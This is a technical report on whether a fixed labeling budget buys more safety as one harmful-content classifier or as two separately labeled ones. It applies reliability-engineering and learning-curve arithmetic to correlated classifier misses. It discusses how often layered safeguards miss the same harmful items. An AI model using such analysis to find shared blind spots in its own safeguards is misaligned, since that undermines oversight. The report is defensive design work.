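# One well-labeled safety classifier or two separately labeled ones: how to spend a fixed labeling budget

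## The choice, and the arithmetic that states it

A safety classifier is a program that scores how likely a piece of text, such as a user's request to an AI system or the system's reply, is to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system blocks the text. Classifiers are one kind of safeguard, a component that can stop a harmful request, output or action. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers that researchers at the AI company Anthropic built to keep information about chemical, biological and similar weapons from users. One screens the user's input. The other scores the model's reply as the model writes it, so that the system can cut the reply off partway.

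Classifiers of this sort learn from examples labeled harmful or harmless. In the follow-up work by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the label is 1 if a conversation contains content that the model ought to refuse and 0 if it doesn't. People can supply the labels, and so can other language models. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a recent safety classifier, takes its safe-or-unsafe labels from an existing dataset. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then added finer labels for the category of harm and the trick used to get past the safeguards, but only to items already labeled unsafe, to avoid paying for needless labels on safe ones. Sharma and colleagues had language models write the examples too, working from a list of rules about permitted and restricted content. Labels cost money whatever the method, so a developer can afford only a limited number.

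A classifier's miss rate is the share of truly harmful items that it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks. Moving the threshold lowers one rate but raises the other, so a miss rate means very little without the false-alarm rate. Developers usually fix the false-alarm rate and then measure the resulting miss rate. Cunningham and colleagues set several of their thresholds so that a classifier would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. Their final system flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the earlier generation. These numbers are small because nearly all chatbot users are harmless, and Sharma and colleagues treat the frustration of legitimate users as a constraint on the whole design.

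Miss rates also depend on the harm. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) gives figures for Llama-Guard-3-8B, a widely used classifier from Meta. On one curated set of violations, it missed 15% while blocking 9% of harmless items. On a set of malicious instructions planted in the data that an AI agent works with, it missed 46% while blocking 10% of harmless items.

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget for labels. The developer can spend it all on one classifier, or split it evenly between two teams that label different items without talking to each other, and train a separate classifier on each team's labels. With two classifiers, the system runs both and blocks an item if either one flags it, so a harmful item gets through only when both miss it. Each of the two will be worse than the single classifier because it has half the labels. Whether the pair is better depends on how much worse each one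 is and how often both miss the same items.

Some people would spend the whole budget on one classifier, some would split it between two, and some would not choose until they had measured how much the two classifiers' misses overlap. Reliability engineers have argued for decades about much the same choice, between building one good version of a component and building several ordinary ones.

### The engineers' version

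In engineering textbooks, this question is the redundancy allocation problem, which is to decide how many components to install when each one uses up some resource. *Optimum Allocation of Redundancy Among Subsystems Connected in Series* (Bien, 1973), a NASA technical note, describes two forms of the problem. A designer either gets the most reliability from a given amount of the resource or meets a required reliability with as little of it as possible. The resource can be money or, on a spacecraft, weight or volume. In the simplest arrangement, several identical components run side by side, and the subsystem works as long as any one of them does. If each component fails with probability q, all n fail with probability q to the power n. For example, if each component fails one time in ten, a pair fails one time in a hundred. Two classifiers, either of which can block, form a subsystem of this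 kind with n = 2, which engineers call a one-out-of-two system.

That calculation relies on Bien's explicit assumption that each component's reliability does not depend on the state of the others.

Bien's version also falls short of the developer's problem because it treats q as a constant, so the designer chooses only how many components to buy. The developer could also spend the label money on making one component better. *The Evolution of System Reliability Optimization*, by Coit and Zio, describes the wider family of problems. In the reliability allocation problem, the structure of the system is fixed and the designer decides how good to make each part, with better parts costing more. In the reliability-redundancy allocation problem, the designer chooses both the number of parts and the quality of each, under the same limits on cost. The labeling choice is a small case of this second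 problem, with one subsystem and at most two parts. Even the plain redundancy version, where only the number of parts varies, is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. But the developer has only two options, so it is enough to compute two numbers and compare them.

The relation between cost and reliability does carry over. *Novel General Active Reliability Redundancy Allocation Problems and Algorithm* (2021) gives the usual formula, in which the cost of a component with reliability r is proportional to (−1/ln r)^β. For a reliable component, −1/ln r is close to 1/(1 − r), so the cost grows as a power of the inverse failure rate. With β = 2, halving the failure rate quadruples the cost. A classifier's learning curve, defined below, is the same relation with failure rate as a function of cost. The formula also has a factor that makes each additional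 component cost more than the one before. A real second labeling team would probably bring some similar overhead (hiring, training, separate tools), which the example below ignores.

### Two classifiers, one item

To go beyond Bien's assumption one has to say how far the two classifiers' misses overlap. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for a pair of safeguards that both judge the same input. Write p1 and p2 for the two miss rates. The joint miss rate, the share of harmful items that both let through, is

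joint miss rate = p1·p2 + φ·√( p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2) )

Here φ (phi) is the miss correlation, the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no records. Each classifier's record has a 1 for every harmful item it misses and a 0 for every harmful item it catches. The average of the first record is p1, and its standard deviation is √(p1(1 − p1)). Both classifiers miss an item exactly when the product of its two entries is 1, so the joint miss rate is the average of these products. That average equals the product of the two records' averages plus their covariance, and the covariance is φ times the product of the two standard deviations, so the formula is exact.

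When φ = 0, only the first term remains. This is the independent case, in which failure rates multiply. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares a single safety technique that fails one time in a hundred with a stack of several, which would fail one time in ten billion if their failures were independent. Even a modest correlation can make the combined failure rate much higher. If two classifiers each miss 10% of harmful content and their misses are independent, 1% gets past both. At φ = 0.3, 3.7% does. Misses can be correlated for many reasons. Some items are hard for any classifier, two teams may follow the same faulty guideline, or a single cause may make several redundant components fail together, which is called a common-cause failure.

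Alotaibi and Ahmed also put the matter in conditional form, which is easier to reason with. Adding a second classifier removes the share of the first one's misses that the second catches. If it catches any, harm goes down. Correlation between the two makes the gain smaller but doesn't turn it into a loss. The pair would therefore be the better choice if the second classifier took no labels from the first, but here it takes half of them.

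One property of φ causes trouble in practice. It can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal. A correlation of 1 between two columns of zeros and ones means that the columns match on every item, and matching columns have the same average. If one classifier misses 10% and the other 20%, at least a tenth of the items must fall to the second alone. The most they can share is the full 10%, and putting a joint rate of 0.10 into the formula gives

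φ = (0.10 − 0.02) / 0.12 ≈ 0.67

So the highest possible φ for this pair is 0.67, and at that value the weaker classifier catches nothing that the better one misses. If two classifiers each missed 10%, the same φ would give a joint miss rate of 7%, and the second would still catch three in ten of the first one's misses. This is why Alotaibi and Ahmed warn against comparing raw values of φ across pairs with different miss rates.

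The formula also requires both classifiers to judge the same item in the same form. If one safeguard rewrites the prompt before the next one gets it, or if an attacker crafts a separate prompt against each safeguard, the two columns no longer describe the same items, so the formula doesn't apply.

### What half the labels do to a classifier

The remaining ingredient is how much worse a classifier gets when it loses half its labels. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define a learning curve as a learner's expected error on new data, plotted against the number of training examples. The form that turns up most often in studies of large neural networks is a power law:

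miss rate = a·n^(−b)

where n is the number of labels, a sets the overall level, and the exponent b sets how fast the curve falls. Doubling the labels multiplies the miss rate by 2^(−b), and halving them multiplies it by 2^b. With b = 1/2, a developer who wants half the misses has to buy four times the labels, which is the engineers' cost formula with β = 2.

Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, offers a simple model of why such a curve might appear. A learner meets situations one after another and masters each the first time it comes up, so its failure rate after n examples is the chance that the next situation is new. If all situations are equally common, that chance falls exponentially. If a few are common and a long tail of others is rare, it falls as a power law with exponent s/(s + 1), where s describes how steeply the frequencies drop off; s = 1 gives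 1/2. Harmful requests may behave this way. If a few familiar kinds make up most of them, early labels would cover those kinds, later labels would mostly be repeats, and the remaining misses would be mostly rare kinds. Novikov acknowledges that the learner in this model doesn't generalize from one situation to another. A trained classifier is useful mainly because it generalizes, so the model is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for any particular exponent.

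Theoretical and measured exponents differ somewhat. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) notes that most theoretical work arrives at 1/2 or 1, but reports exponents between 0.07 and 0.35 on real tasks. Viering and Loog cite other measurements between 0.3 and 0.7. *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) presents a toy model that often produces an exponent of 1, and calls that much larger than what most experiments show. An exponent of 1/2 is a reasonable middle value for an illustration, with 1/4 and 1 to show what happens on either side.

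A pure power law falls towards zero, but real error curves often don't. Viering and Loog find that adding a constant, a·n^(−b) + c, frequently improves the fit, because on hard problems some error remains however many examples the learner gets. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) found such a floor in safety probes, the classifiers closest to this report's subject. These are small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. Wu and Wei trained them on between 32 and a million labels, and the error fell towards a level that depended on the size of the underlying model. Most of their measurements use an error score averaged over all thresholds, but they got similarly good fits for the miss rate at a fixed 1% false-alarm rate, which is the measure the example uses.

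### The break-even correlation

Let p be the miss rate of one classifier trained on the whole budget, and q the miss rate of each of two classifiers trained on half. Since the two have equal rates, the joint miss rate simplifies to q² + φ·q(1 − q). The pair lets through less harm than the single classifier as long as this is below p. Setting the two equal and solving for φ gives the break-even correlation:

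φ* = (p − q²) / ( q(1 − q) )

If the two classifiers' misses correlate more strongly than φ*, the developer should have spent the budget on one classifier. Below φ*, the pair was the better choice, at least for reducing misses.

The figures in this example are round and don't come from a real developer. The budget buys 20,000 labels at $1 each. One classifier trained on all of them misses 10% of harmful items at a 1% false-alarm rate. The miss rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the label count, so a classifier trained on 10,000 labels misses 10% × √2, or 14.1%, at the same false-alarm rate. Out of 1,000 harmful items, the single classifier lets through 100, and each of the two trained on 10,000 labels lets through 141. How many the pair lets through together depends on φ.

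| Miss correlation φ | Harmful items past both, per 1,000 | Past the single classifier, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 44 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 69 | 100 |
| 0.66 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 117 | 100 |
| 1 | 141 | 100 |

With independent misses the pair has a joint rate of 2.0%, a fifth of the single classifier's. Break-even comes at

φ* = (0.10 − 0.02) / (0.1414 × 0.8586) ≈ 0.66

A correlation of 0.66 is high by most standards, so the arithmetic alone tends to favor the pair. It is unclear how much weight this deserves, because two classifiers trained to recognize the same kinds of harm may well be strongly correlated.

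The break-even φ of 0.66 is easier to interpret in conditional form. The pair wins if the second classifier lets through less than p/q of the first one's misses, and under a power law p/q is 2^(−b). With b = 1/2 that is 71%, so the second classifier has to catch at least 29% of what the first one misses, or about 41 of the 141. This threshold depends only on the exponent, not on how good the classifiers are. The break-even φ does change a little with the single classifier's miss rate. It would be 0.70 if that classifier missed 1%, and 0.59 if it missed 20%.

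The exponent moves it a good deal more.

| Learning-curve exponent b | Miss rate with half the labels | Joint rate if misses are independent | Break-even φ | Share of the first's misses that the second must catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 11.9% | 1.4% | 0.82 | 16% |
| 1/2 | 14.1% | 2.0% | 0.66 | 29% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 4.0% | 0.38 | 50% |

When the curve is flat, the second 10,000 labels improve the single classifier only slightly, so the pair can share many misses and still match it. When the curve is steep, losing those labels does more harm, and the second classifier has to catch half of the first one's misses just to make up for the loss. A floor on the miss rate, like a flat curve, lets the pair share more misses. If 5 of the single classifier's 10 points of misses were a floor that no number of labels could remove, and only the other 5 followed the square-root rule, half the labels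 would give a miss rate of 12.1% and the break-even would rise to 0.80.

A developer could also split the labels unevenly, with 15,000 for a main classifier and 5,000 for a second one. The square-root rule then gives miss rates of 11.5% and 20%, and independent misses would give a joint rate of 2.3%, barely worse than with equal halves. For the pair to beat the single classifier, the second classifier has to catch only 13% of the main one's misses, though a weaker classifier may not catch even that many. The break-even φ is about 0.60, compared with 0.66 for the equal split, but this is not a stricter requirement, because φ for this pair cannot go above 0.72. The equal split keeps the arithmetic simple, because both miss rates are the same and φ can go up to 1.

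All of these figures favor the pair because they allow it more false alarms than the single classifier. Each of the two classifiers blocks 1% of harmless items, and the system blocks anything either one flags, so the pair can block up to 2% of harmless items. Holding the pair to the single classifier's 1% would require stricter thresholds on both classifiers, so each would miss more harmful items and the break-even correlation would fall below 0.66.

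## The case for spending every label on one classifier

A company that needs a dependable program can spend its whole budget on one version, or it can pay several teams to write the program separately and compare the outputs as the versions run, which engineers call N-version programming. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, argued for the single version in *Using simplicity to control complexity* (Sha, 2001). Sha questioned the common belief that diverse software is robust, and asked how a program's reliability depends on its complexity and on the resources available for writing it.

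The argument starts from ordinary observations about programming. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois course slides based on Sha's own, states them as postulates. More complex programs have more bugs. Programmers fix the obvious bugs quickly, but the last few are much harder to find. Every project also has a finite budget, so if n teams each write a version for diversity, each team gets one nth of the effort. The slides compare the choice to either spreading eggs across several baskets or bullet-proofing one basket.

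### Sha's formula

The slides then give a formula for reliability that fits the postulates:

R = exp(−kCt/E)

R is the probability that the program runs for a time t without failing. E is the effort spent on it, C is its complexity, and k is a constant that sets the units. Engineers commonly write reliability as exp(−λt), where λ is the failure rate, so in Sha's formula λ = kC/E. Doubling the complexity doubles the failure rate, and doubling the effort halves it. The formula also implies that the last bugs take a lot of effort to remove. When failures are rare, the probability of failure is close to kCt/E, so a team that has brought it down to 10% must double its total effort to reach 5% and double it again to reach 2.5%.

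Splitting the effort n ways replaces E with E/n, which multiplies the exponent by n and so raises R to the power n. If the whole budget produces one version with 90% reliability, splitting it produces two versions with 81% each or three with 73% each. According to the slides, diversity is not the better option. Pike, in *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time*, interprets Sha as almost always preferring one version to three that vote, even if the three have uncorrelated faults.

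### What the formula gives when failures are independent

A single full-effort version with reliability R fails with probability 1 − R. Two half-effort versions each have reliability R², so a system that works as long as either of them works fails with probability (1 − R²)², assuming independent failures. The pair is more reliable whenever R² + R > 1, which means R is above about 0.618 and the single version would fail less than about 38% of the time.

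Splitting the effort for a vote helps only when the single version is already much more reliable. If three versions each get a third of the effort, each has reliability r = R³, and a two-out-of-three vote is right with probability 3r² − 2r³. This exceeds the single version's reliability, R, only if R is above about 0.956, which means a failure rate below about 4.4%.

| One version, full effort | Two versions, half effort each, either suffices | Three versions, a third each, two must agree |
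|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 96% |
| 20% | 13% | 48% |
| 10% | 3.6% | 18% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 5.5% |
| 1% | 0.04% | 0.26% |

*Probability of failure under Sha's formula, with independent failures.*

Sha's conclusion depends on the voting rule and on how reliable the single version already is. Under the formula, one version is more reliable than three that vote until its reliability reaches 95.6%, so a graph that stops before that point shows the single version ahead throughout. Programs that compute a steering angle need a vote because nobody can tell which of two disagreeing outputs is correct. A safety system can block whenever its classifiers disagree, so the 38% threshold is the relevant one for misses. Most usable classifiers would have miss rates below that, though not on every task. Llama-Guard-3-8B, for example, misses 46% of planted instructions.

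The postulates don't determine the exact formula either. If E were replaced by its square root, complexity would still cause bugs and the last bugs would still be the hardest to find, but the thresholds would rise to about 78% for the pair and 15% for the vote. The postulate about the last bugs works against Sha's conclusion, because the harder those bugs are to find, the less the single version gains from the second half of the budget, and the less the developer gives up by spending that half elsewhere.

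Another problem with applying the formula to classifiers is that R is the probability of getting through a whole mission, and the slides treat components like hardware that stays failed after one failure. Under that assumption redundancy does badly on long missions, and according to the slides, three voting components end up less reliable than one. But a classifier that misses one request still works on the next. Suppose a single classifier misses 1% of harmful requests, two half-effort versions miss 2% each, and an attacker sends 100 harmful requests. If misses are independent from one request to the next, the single classifier lets at least one through with probability 63%. If each half-effort version stayed failed after its first miss, both would have failed by the end with probability 75%. In reality the attacker needs a single request that both miss, and if the two also miss independently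 of each other, the chance of finding one in 100 tries is 3.9%.

### Correlation, set-up and upkeep

I think the better arguments for one version are therefore the ones that the formula leaves out, and correlated failure is the most important.

When failures are rare, Sha's formula behaves like a learning curve with an exponent of 1, so two versions beat one only if their failures are weakly correlated. For a single version that fails 10% of the time, the break-even correlation is 0.42, compared with 0.66 on the square-root curve.

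Correlation also reduces the benefit of a second version most when independence would make that benefit largest. If the single version fails 1% of the time, two independent half-effort versions fail together 0.04% of the time, but a correlation of only 0.1 raises that to 0.23%. The pair is still about four times better than the single version, but independence would make it 25 times better. Pike argues that N-version programming does improve reliability, but that even a small probability of correlated faults shrinks the improvement until other methods are better value. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that such faults are likely because programmers with the same training, language or reference materials tend to misread a specification in the same way. It also cites Hatton's opposite conclusion, that several versions can be worth having even without independence.

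A second classifier also adds fixed costs. *Galapagos* (2024), which uses language models to generate program variants, puts the cost of developing N versions at no less than N times the cost of one. For labeling, the fixed costs are those of hiring, training and equipping another team and writing its guidelines. Suppose these take $4,000 of the developer's $20,000. Each team can then label 8,000 items, each classifier misses 15.8%, and the break-even correlation falls from 0.66 to 0.56. If they take $10,000, it falls to 0.38. Set-up costs alone would rarely make one classifier the better choice, since with independent misses they could reach $16,000 before the pair lost its lead. But the higher they are, the less correlation it takes to erase that lead.

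These costs may be falling. *Jas* (2026) attributes the decline of N-version programming to its expense and to correlated failures, and argues that AI coding tools have greatly weakened the objection about expense. Shape of Code's *reliability via n version programming* (2026) cites a project that used language models to write 34 chess engines in 17 programming languages. A developer who gets labels from language models could likewise add a second "team" for little money, but two similar models may well make similar mistakes.

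Two classifiers take more work to maintain than one. *Galapagos* lists extra maintenance, computing and memory among the drawbacks of running several versions, along with difficulty making them work together. When the developer changes the policy on what counts as harmful, relabeling costs about the same as for one classifier, because the total number of labels is the same. But the developer has to revise two sets of guidelines, retrain two classifiers and reset two thresholds.

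### One model or several on the same data

Researchers can test the choice directly by training one model on all the data and several models on a share each. The single model tends to be slightly more accurate. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025) reports results for SISA, a method that trains separate models on separate shards of the data so that deleting an example means retraining only part of the system. On three datasets, the combined models lost less than 0.7 percentage points of accuracy compared with standard training. A loss that small can still matter, because on one dataset the combined models were right 98.9% of the time, and at that level even half a point is a large share of the remaining errors.

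The loss can be bigger when data are scarce. *Multi-head committees enable direct uncertainty prediction for atomistic foundation models* (2025) describes a model of atomic structures with several output heads, each making its own prediction. Training the heads on disjoint subsets of the data made them more diverse, but accuracy dropped significantly when the original dataset was extremely small. *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* (2025) deals with organizations that cannot pool their data. Combining their separately trained networks worked better than using one organization's data, but worse than methods that share the data. Connecting the networks internally, or "stitching" them, closed much of that gap.

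*Adapter Thickets* (Williams, Tureci and Narasimhan, 2026) is the closest match to the labeling choice, and its result goes against Sha. Williams, Tureci and Narasimhan trained language models on 2,000 math problems, rewarding correct answers. They compared training one adapter (a small set of added weights) on all the problems with dividing the problems and the training budget among 2, 4, 8 or 16 adapters. Every system then produced 160 answers per problem and gave the most common one. Dividing the budget did better in all 16 combinations of model and number of adapters, by 0.8 to 6.3 percentage points.

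The reason was that as the single adapter trained, its individual answers became more accurate but its wrong answers became more alike. On Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between errors rose from 0.28 to 0.46, and the vote's accuracy fell 7 points from its peak. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off in ordinary programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

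But for a developer choosing between one classifier and two, this is weaker evidence than 16 wins out of 16 suggests. When the budget was divided between only two adapters, they did worse than the untrained model on three of the four models, and they beat a single adapter stopped halfway through training on only two. The comparison also used a majority vote among 160 answers, which puts a model that repeats itself at a disadvantage. A safety classifier gives one score per item, so single-answer accuracy is the more relevant measure, and full training improved it on every model. But splitting the budget lost little accuracy by this measure. On the two models that gained most from training, adapters with a half or a quarter of the budget kept 85–95% of the gain.

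Other studies get the benefit of several models without dividing the data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the members of an ensemble trained on the same fixed dataset but differed in their starting weights and in the order of the examples. Either difference alone gave most of the benefit. An ensemble of three outperformed the limit that a well-tuned single model approached as it grew. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) held the total number of parameters fixed as well as the data, and found that ensembles become competitive with one larger model only at larger scales. As models grow, the disagreement that averaging can remove shrinks more slowly than the error that the members share.

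This suggests that the case for concentration is stronger if the developer puts every label into one dataset and trains two classifiers on all of it. In the developer's example, each would miss 10% of harmful items. Assuming a correlation of 0.8 between their misses, 8.2% would get past both. Two separately labeled classifiers would let fewer through only if the correlation between their misses were below 0.51. This comparison is also fairer than comparing one classifier with two, because both pairs bring a second set of false alarms. Training and running the second classifier would take more computing but no more labels. How much it adds would depend on how separately the two were trained, since Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also found that models disagree less the more of their training they share. Both classifiers would still learn from any wrong labels in the dataset.

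### A simple backup

Sha proposed pairing the single version with a much simpler component that meets only the safety requirement. The slides illustrate this with a student, Joe, who has to write a sorting program. Joe is sure to get bubble sort right, but it is slow, and he has only a 50% chance of getting the faster quick sort right. A correct, fast program earns an A, a correct but slow one a B, and an incorrect one an F. Joe should run quick sort, check the result, and fall back on bubble sort if the check fails.

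In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) describes the safeguards. The fast program may rearrange the items but cannot add, delete or change any. A quick check confirms that the output is in order, and a timer catches a program that takes too long. If anything goes wrong, a formally verified bubble sort sorts the items instead, so the result is correct whatever is wrong with the fast program. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is new and sophisticated, and its secondary controller uses Boeing 747 control laws that had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

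In Sha's formula, a simple backup needs little effort because its complexity, C, is small. Suppose its task is a tenth as complex as the main program's and it gets a tenth of the effort. It then fails as often as a main program with the full budget would, say 10% of the time. The main program, left with nine tenths of the effort, fails 11% of the time. If failures are independent, both fail together 1.1% of the time, compared with 3.6% for two equally complex versions that split the effort equally. Pike finds independence more plausible for different programs than for several versions of the same one, but asks whether it really holds.

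*Trade-offs in developing fault tolerant software* (Vaidya, Singh and Krishna, 1993) analyzes how to divide a fixed total testing time among a system's modules to make the whole system as reliable as possible. The systems it covers are built from recovery blocks, in which an acceptance test checks a module's output and a backup module takes over if the output fails. Sha's sorting program works this way. The best division depends on how the modules interact, and the acceptance test complicates the choice because a test that catches more errors may also reject more correct outputs. Sha's formula suggests that a smaller share is enough for the backup only if its job is easier. For two equally complex versions, a three-to-one split gives a joint failure rate of 4.5%, compared with 3.6% for an equal split.

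The developer could give the second classifier an easier job, such as recognizing only the worst harms. If it got 2,000 of the 20,000 labels, the main classifier, with 18,000, would miss about 105 of every 1,000 harmful items instead of 100. The narrow classifier would then have to catch only six of those 105 to leave the developer better off. It might still catch fewer than six if the main classifier already catches nearly all of the worst harms.

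This only works if the safety requirement has a simple core. In *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a dissertation that Sha supervised, Crenshaw (2008) calls the design useless for problems that don't divide into a minimal set of features and a desired set. Some rules for AI agents do divide that way. For example, a few lines of code can stop an agent from sending money without a person's approval, and they need no labels. Judging whether a written answer would help someone build a weapon is much harder to simplify, so a backup might need nearly as many labels as the main classifier.

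## The case for a second, separately labeled classifier

Contrary to Sha, Les Hatton concluded in *N-version design versus one good version* (1997) that diverse versions running in parallel are significantly more reliable than a single version built to the highest current standard. He also judged them worth their cost in the long run, especially where failures are expensive.

This conclusion can hold even if the versions' failures are correlated. Several versions are the better purchase if the drop in failures from one version failing alone to all of them failing together is a larger factor than the drop from spending all the money on a single version. In the developer's example, going from 10,000 labels to 20,000 cuts a single classifier's miss rate from 14.1% to 10%, a factor of 1.41. The pair is therefore better if each member alone misses more than 1.41 times as often as both miss together.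 Under Sha's formula, each would have to miss more than twice as often.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Most arguments about the first ratio go back to an experiment that John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California at Irvine published in 1986. Graduate students and senior undergraduates wrote 27 versions of one program, nine in Virginia and 18 in Irvine, from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar echoes whether a missile was on its way. The students tested their own work, and each version then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 typical inputs. Each version got a different set of inputs so that the test would not filter out the faults that several versions shared.

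Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs, drawn to resemble realistic use. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on 0.9% of the inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they insist that rejecting independence was their only conclusion.

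The criticisms came mainly from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students. They blamed the result on a casual development process and said that their own, stricter experiments had produced different results. Knight and Leveson answer that those experiments had counted faults and never tested whether failures coincided. A NASA-led group ran that test on 20 programs written under a method close to the critics' own, and also rejected the hypothesis that failures were independent.

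The reply also reports that many of the coincident failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the two programs. By analogy, two classifiers may often miss the same items even if their teams' labels share few identical errors. To find out how often this happens, a developer has to run both classifiers on the same harmful examples.

### Sixty-four times better, thirty times worse

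Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014), in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, reanalyzed the published data by pairing each Virginia version with each Irvine version, for 162 pairs. A pair fails only if both versions fail on the same input, as in a one-out-of-two system. The mean failure probability was 70.2 in 100,000 for a single version and 1.09 in 100,000 for a pair.

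Over ten million inputs, an average version would fail 7,020 times and an average pair 109 times, so the pair is about 64 times better. If failures were independent, multiplying the two universities' separate average failure rates (4.33 and 8.37 in 10,000) would give the pair fewer than four failures, a roughly 1,900-fold improvement over one version. The pair's 109 failures are about 30 times as many as independence would give.

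The versions' failures overlapped only slightly, even though the result was "thirty times worse" than independence predicts. The correlation between the failures of a randomly chosen pair was about 0.02. On the inputs that the Virginia versions got wrong, their Irvine partners were right 97.5% of the time. When failures are this rare, independence predicts so few joint failures that even a slight correlation produces many times more. Popov and colleagues complain that many people take the experiment as proof that diversity is useless. They quote Pike's post as an example, though Pike does grant that extra versions bring some improvement.

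Neither of these ratios can be assumed to hold for the next project, as Popov and colleagues show with a thought experiment. Suppose both teams improved until their versions failed 100 times less often. If a pair always fails 64 times less often than one version, the pair also improves 100-fold, and its failure probability falls to about one in ten million. If a pair always fails 30 times as often as it would if the versions failed independently, it improves 10,000-fold, to about one in a billion. The two ratios therefore can't both be constants of the method, and there is no theoretical basis for treating either one as constant.

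With the developer's classifiers, the results are absurd. If two classifiers each miss 14.1% and their misses are independent, the pair misses 2.0%, which makes it only seven times better than one classifier. Thirty times 2.0% is 60%, but a pair cannot miss more than either member does alone. A pair 64 times better than one member would miss 0.22%, about nine times less than independence gives.

Knight and Leveson also list failure rates from other experiments for three versions that vote, and the two ratios vary widely across those experiments.

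| Experiment | One version fails | Three voting versions fail | Times better than one version | Times worse than independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson, 27 versions | 0.07% | 0.004% | 18 | 27 |
| NASA, 20 versions | 0.6% | 0.02% | 30 | 1.9 |
| Kelly, 18 versions | 27% | 20% | 1.4 | 1.1 |

*The last two columns follow from the rounded rates in the others.*

Kelly's versions came close to what independence predicts, but they were so unreliable that they gained almost nothing from voting. That experiment deserves less weight than the other two because it used only 100 inputs, and Knight and Leveson suspect Kelly may have picked them to be difficult. Still, a classifier that misses 14% of harmful items is closer in reliability to Kelly's programs than to programs that fail seven times in 10,000.

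### What the second version costs

The factor of 64 doesn't settle Hatton's question by itself, because two students did about twice the work of one and the experiment didn't include single versions written with double the effort. Under Sha's formula, a single version would need 64 times the effort to match the average pair, and on a square-root curve it would need about 4,000 times. Hatton would still be right about programs of this kind even if either figure were off by a large factor.

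Industrial evidence also supports a second version, though less dramatically. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes a 1985 experiment in which Anderson and colleagues built a two-version system to commercial standards. The second version masked about 70% of the failures that the first would have had alone. The developer's second classifier has to catch only 29% of the first one's misses, or 50% if the learning curve is as steep as in Sha's formula. Even so, Littlewood and colleagues consider it unsettled whether a limited budget is better spent on one version or two. They are most doubtful about a second version when a manager can freely move effort from one version to the other, as the developer can, and least doubtful when a project has already done everything useful to improve each version or can only combine existing products.

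A second version may also cost less than the first. The textbook chapter *Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues* cites several experiments in which two versions cost less than twice as much as one, and three cost about twice as much. Kanoun examined the working hours on a real industrial system and found that the second version added about 64% to the cost of the first. Coding and unit testing cost 134% as much as they did for the first version, while functional specification cost only a quarter as much.

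Two teams can share a written policy, a labeling tool and a test set, so the developer pays for those once. The only benefit of sharing is avoiding some repeated set-up costs. Each team still gets only half of the money left for labels, and the miss rates still rise by a factor of √2.

Comparing the outputs of two classifiers can also save labeling. *Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues* reports that Panzl found that developing two versions of a program and comparing their outputs raised the initial cost by 77% but cut the remaining errors from 69 to 2. A developer could likewise run two classifiers on unlabeled traffic and have people label only the items on which they disagree. Those labels would be unusually informative because at least one classifier is wrong on each item. But this method would never find items that both classifiers miss, and training both on the same new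 labels would make them more alike.

### Why separate teams miss the same items

Knight and Leveson's students wrote their programs independently, but the programs tended to fail on the same inputs. Eckhardt and Lee's 1985 explanation for such shared failures, which Littlewood and colleagues set out in full, is that some inputs are harder than others, and the hard ones tend to be hard for everyone.

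The model treats writing a program as a random draw from all the programs that a team might have written. For each input x, the difficulty θ(x) is the probability that a program drawn this way fails on x. Two teams that work entirely separately make two independent draws, so on a given input both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

joint failure rate = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

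The first term is what we would get if failures were independent. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Nothing in the derivation depends on the draw being a program. Eckhardt and Lee did not write about classifiers, but training a classifier on one team's labels is also a draw, from all the classifiers that such a team's labels might have produced. Suppose that 80% of harmful items are easy, and that a classifier trained on 10,000 labels misses an easy one with probability 5%. The other 20% are hard, and it misses those with probability 50%. Its overall miss rate is

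0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.14

which is almost exactly the rate in the developer's example. Two separately labeled classifiers both miss an item with probability

0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.50² = 0.052

If the two classifiers' misses were independent, the chance of both missing an item would be 0.14², or about 0.020. The difference of 0.032 is the variance of the difficulty. The teams in this example share no labels or labeling mistakes, so the overlap comes entirely from the mix of easy and hard items. When the first classifier misses an item, the chance that the item is hard rises from 20% to 71%, and the second classifier's chance of missing it rises from 14% to 37%.

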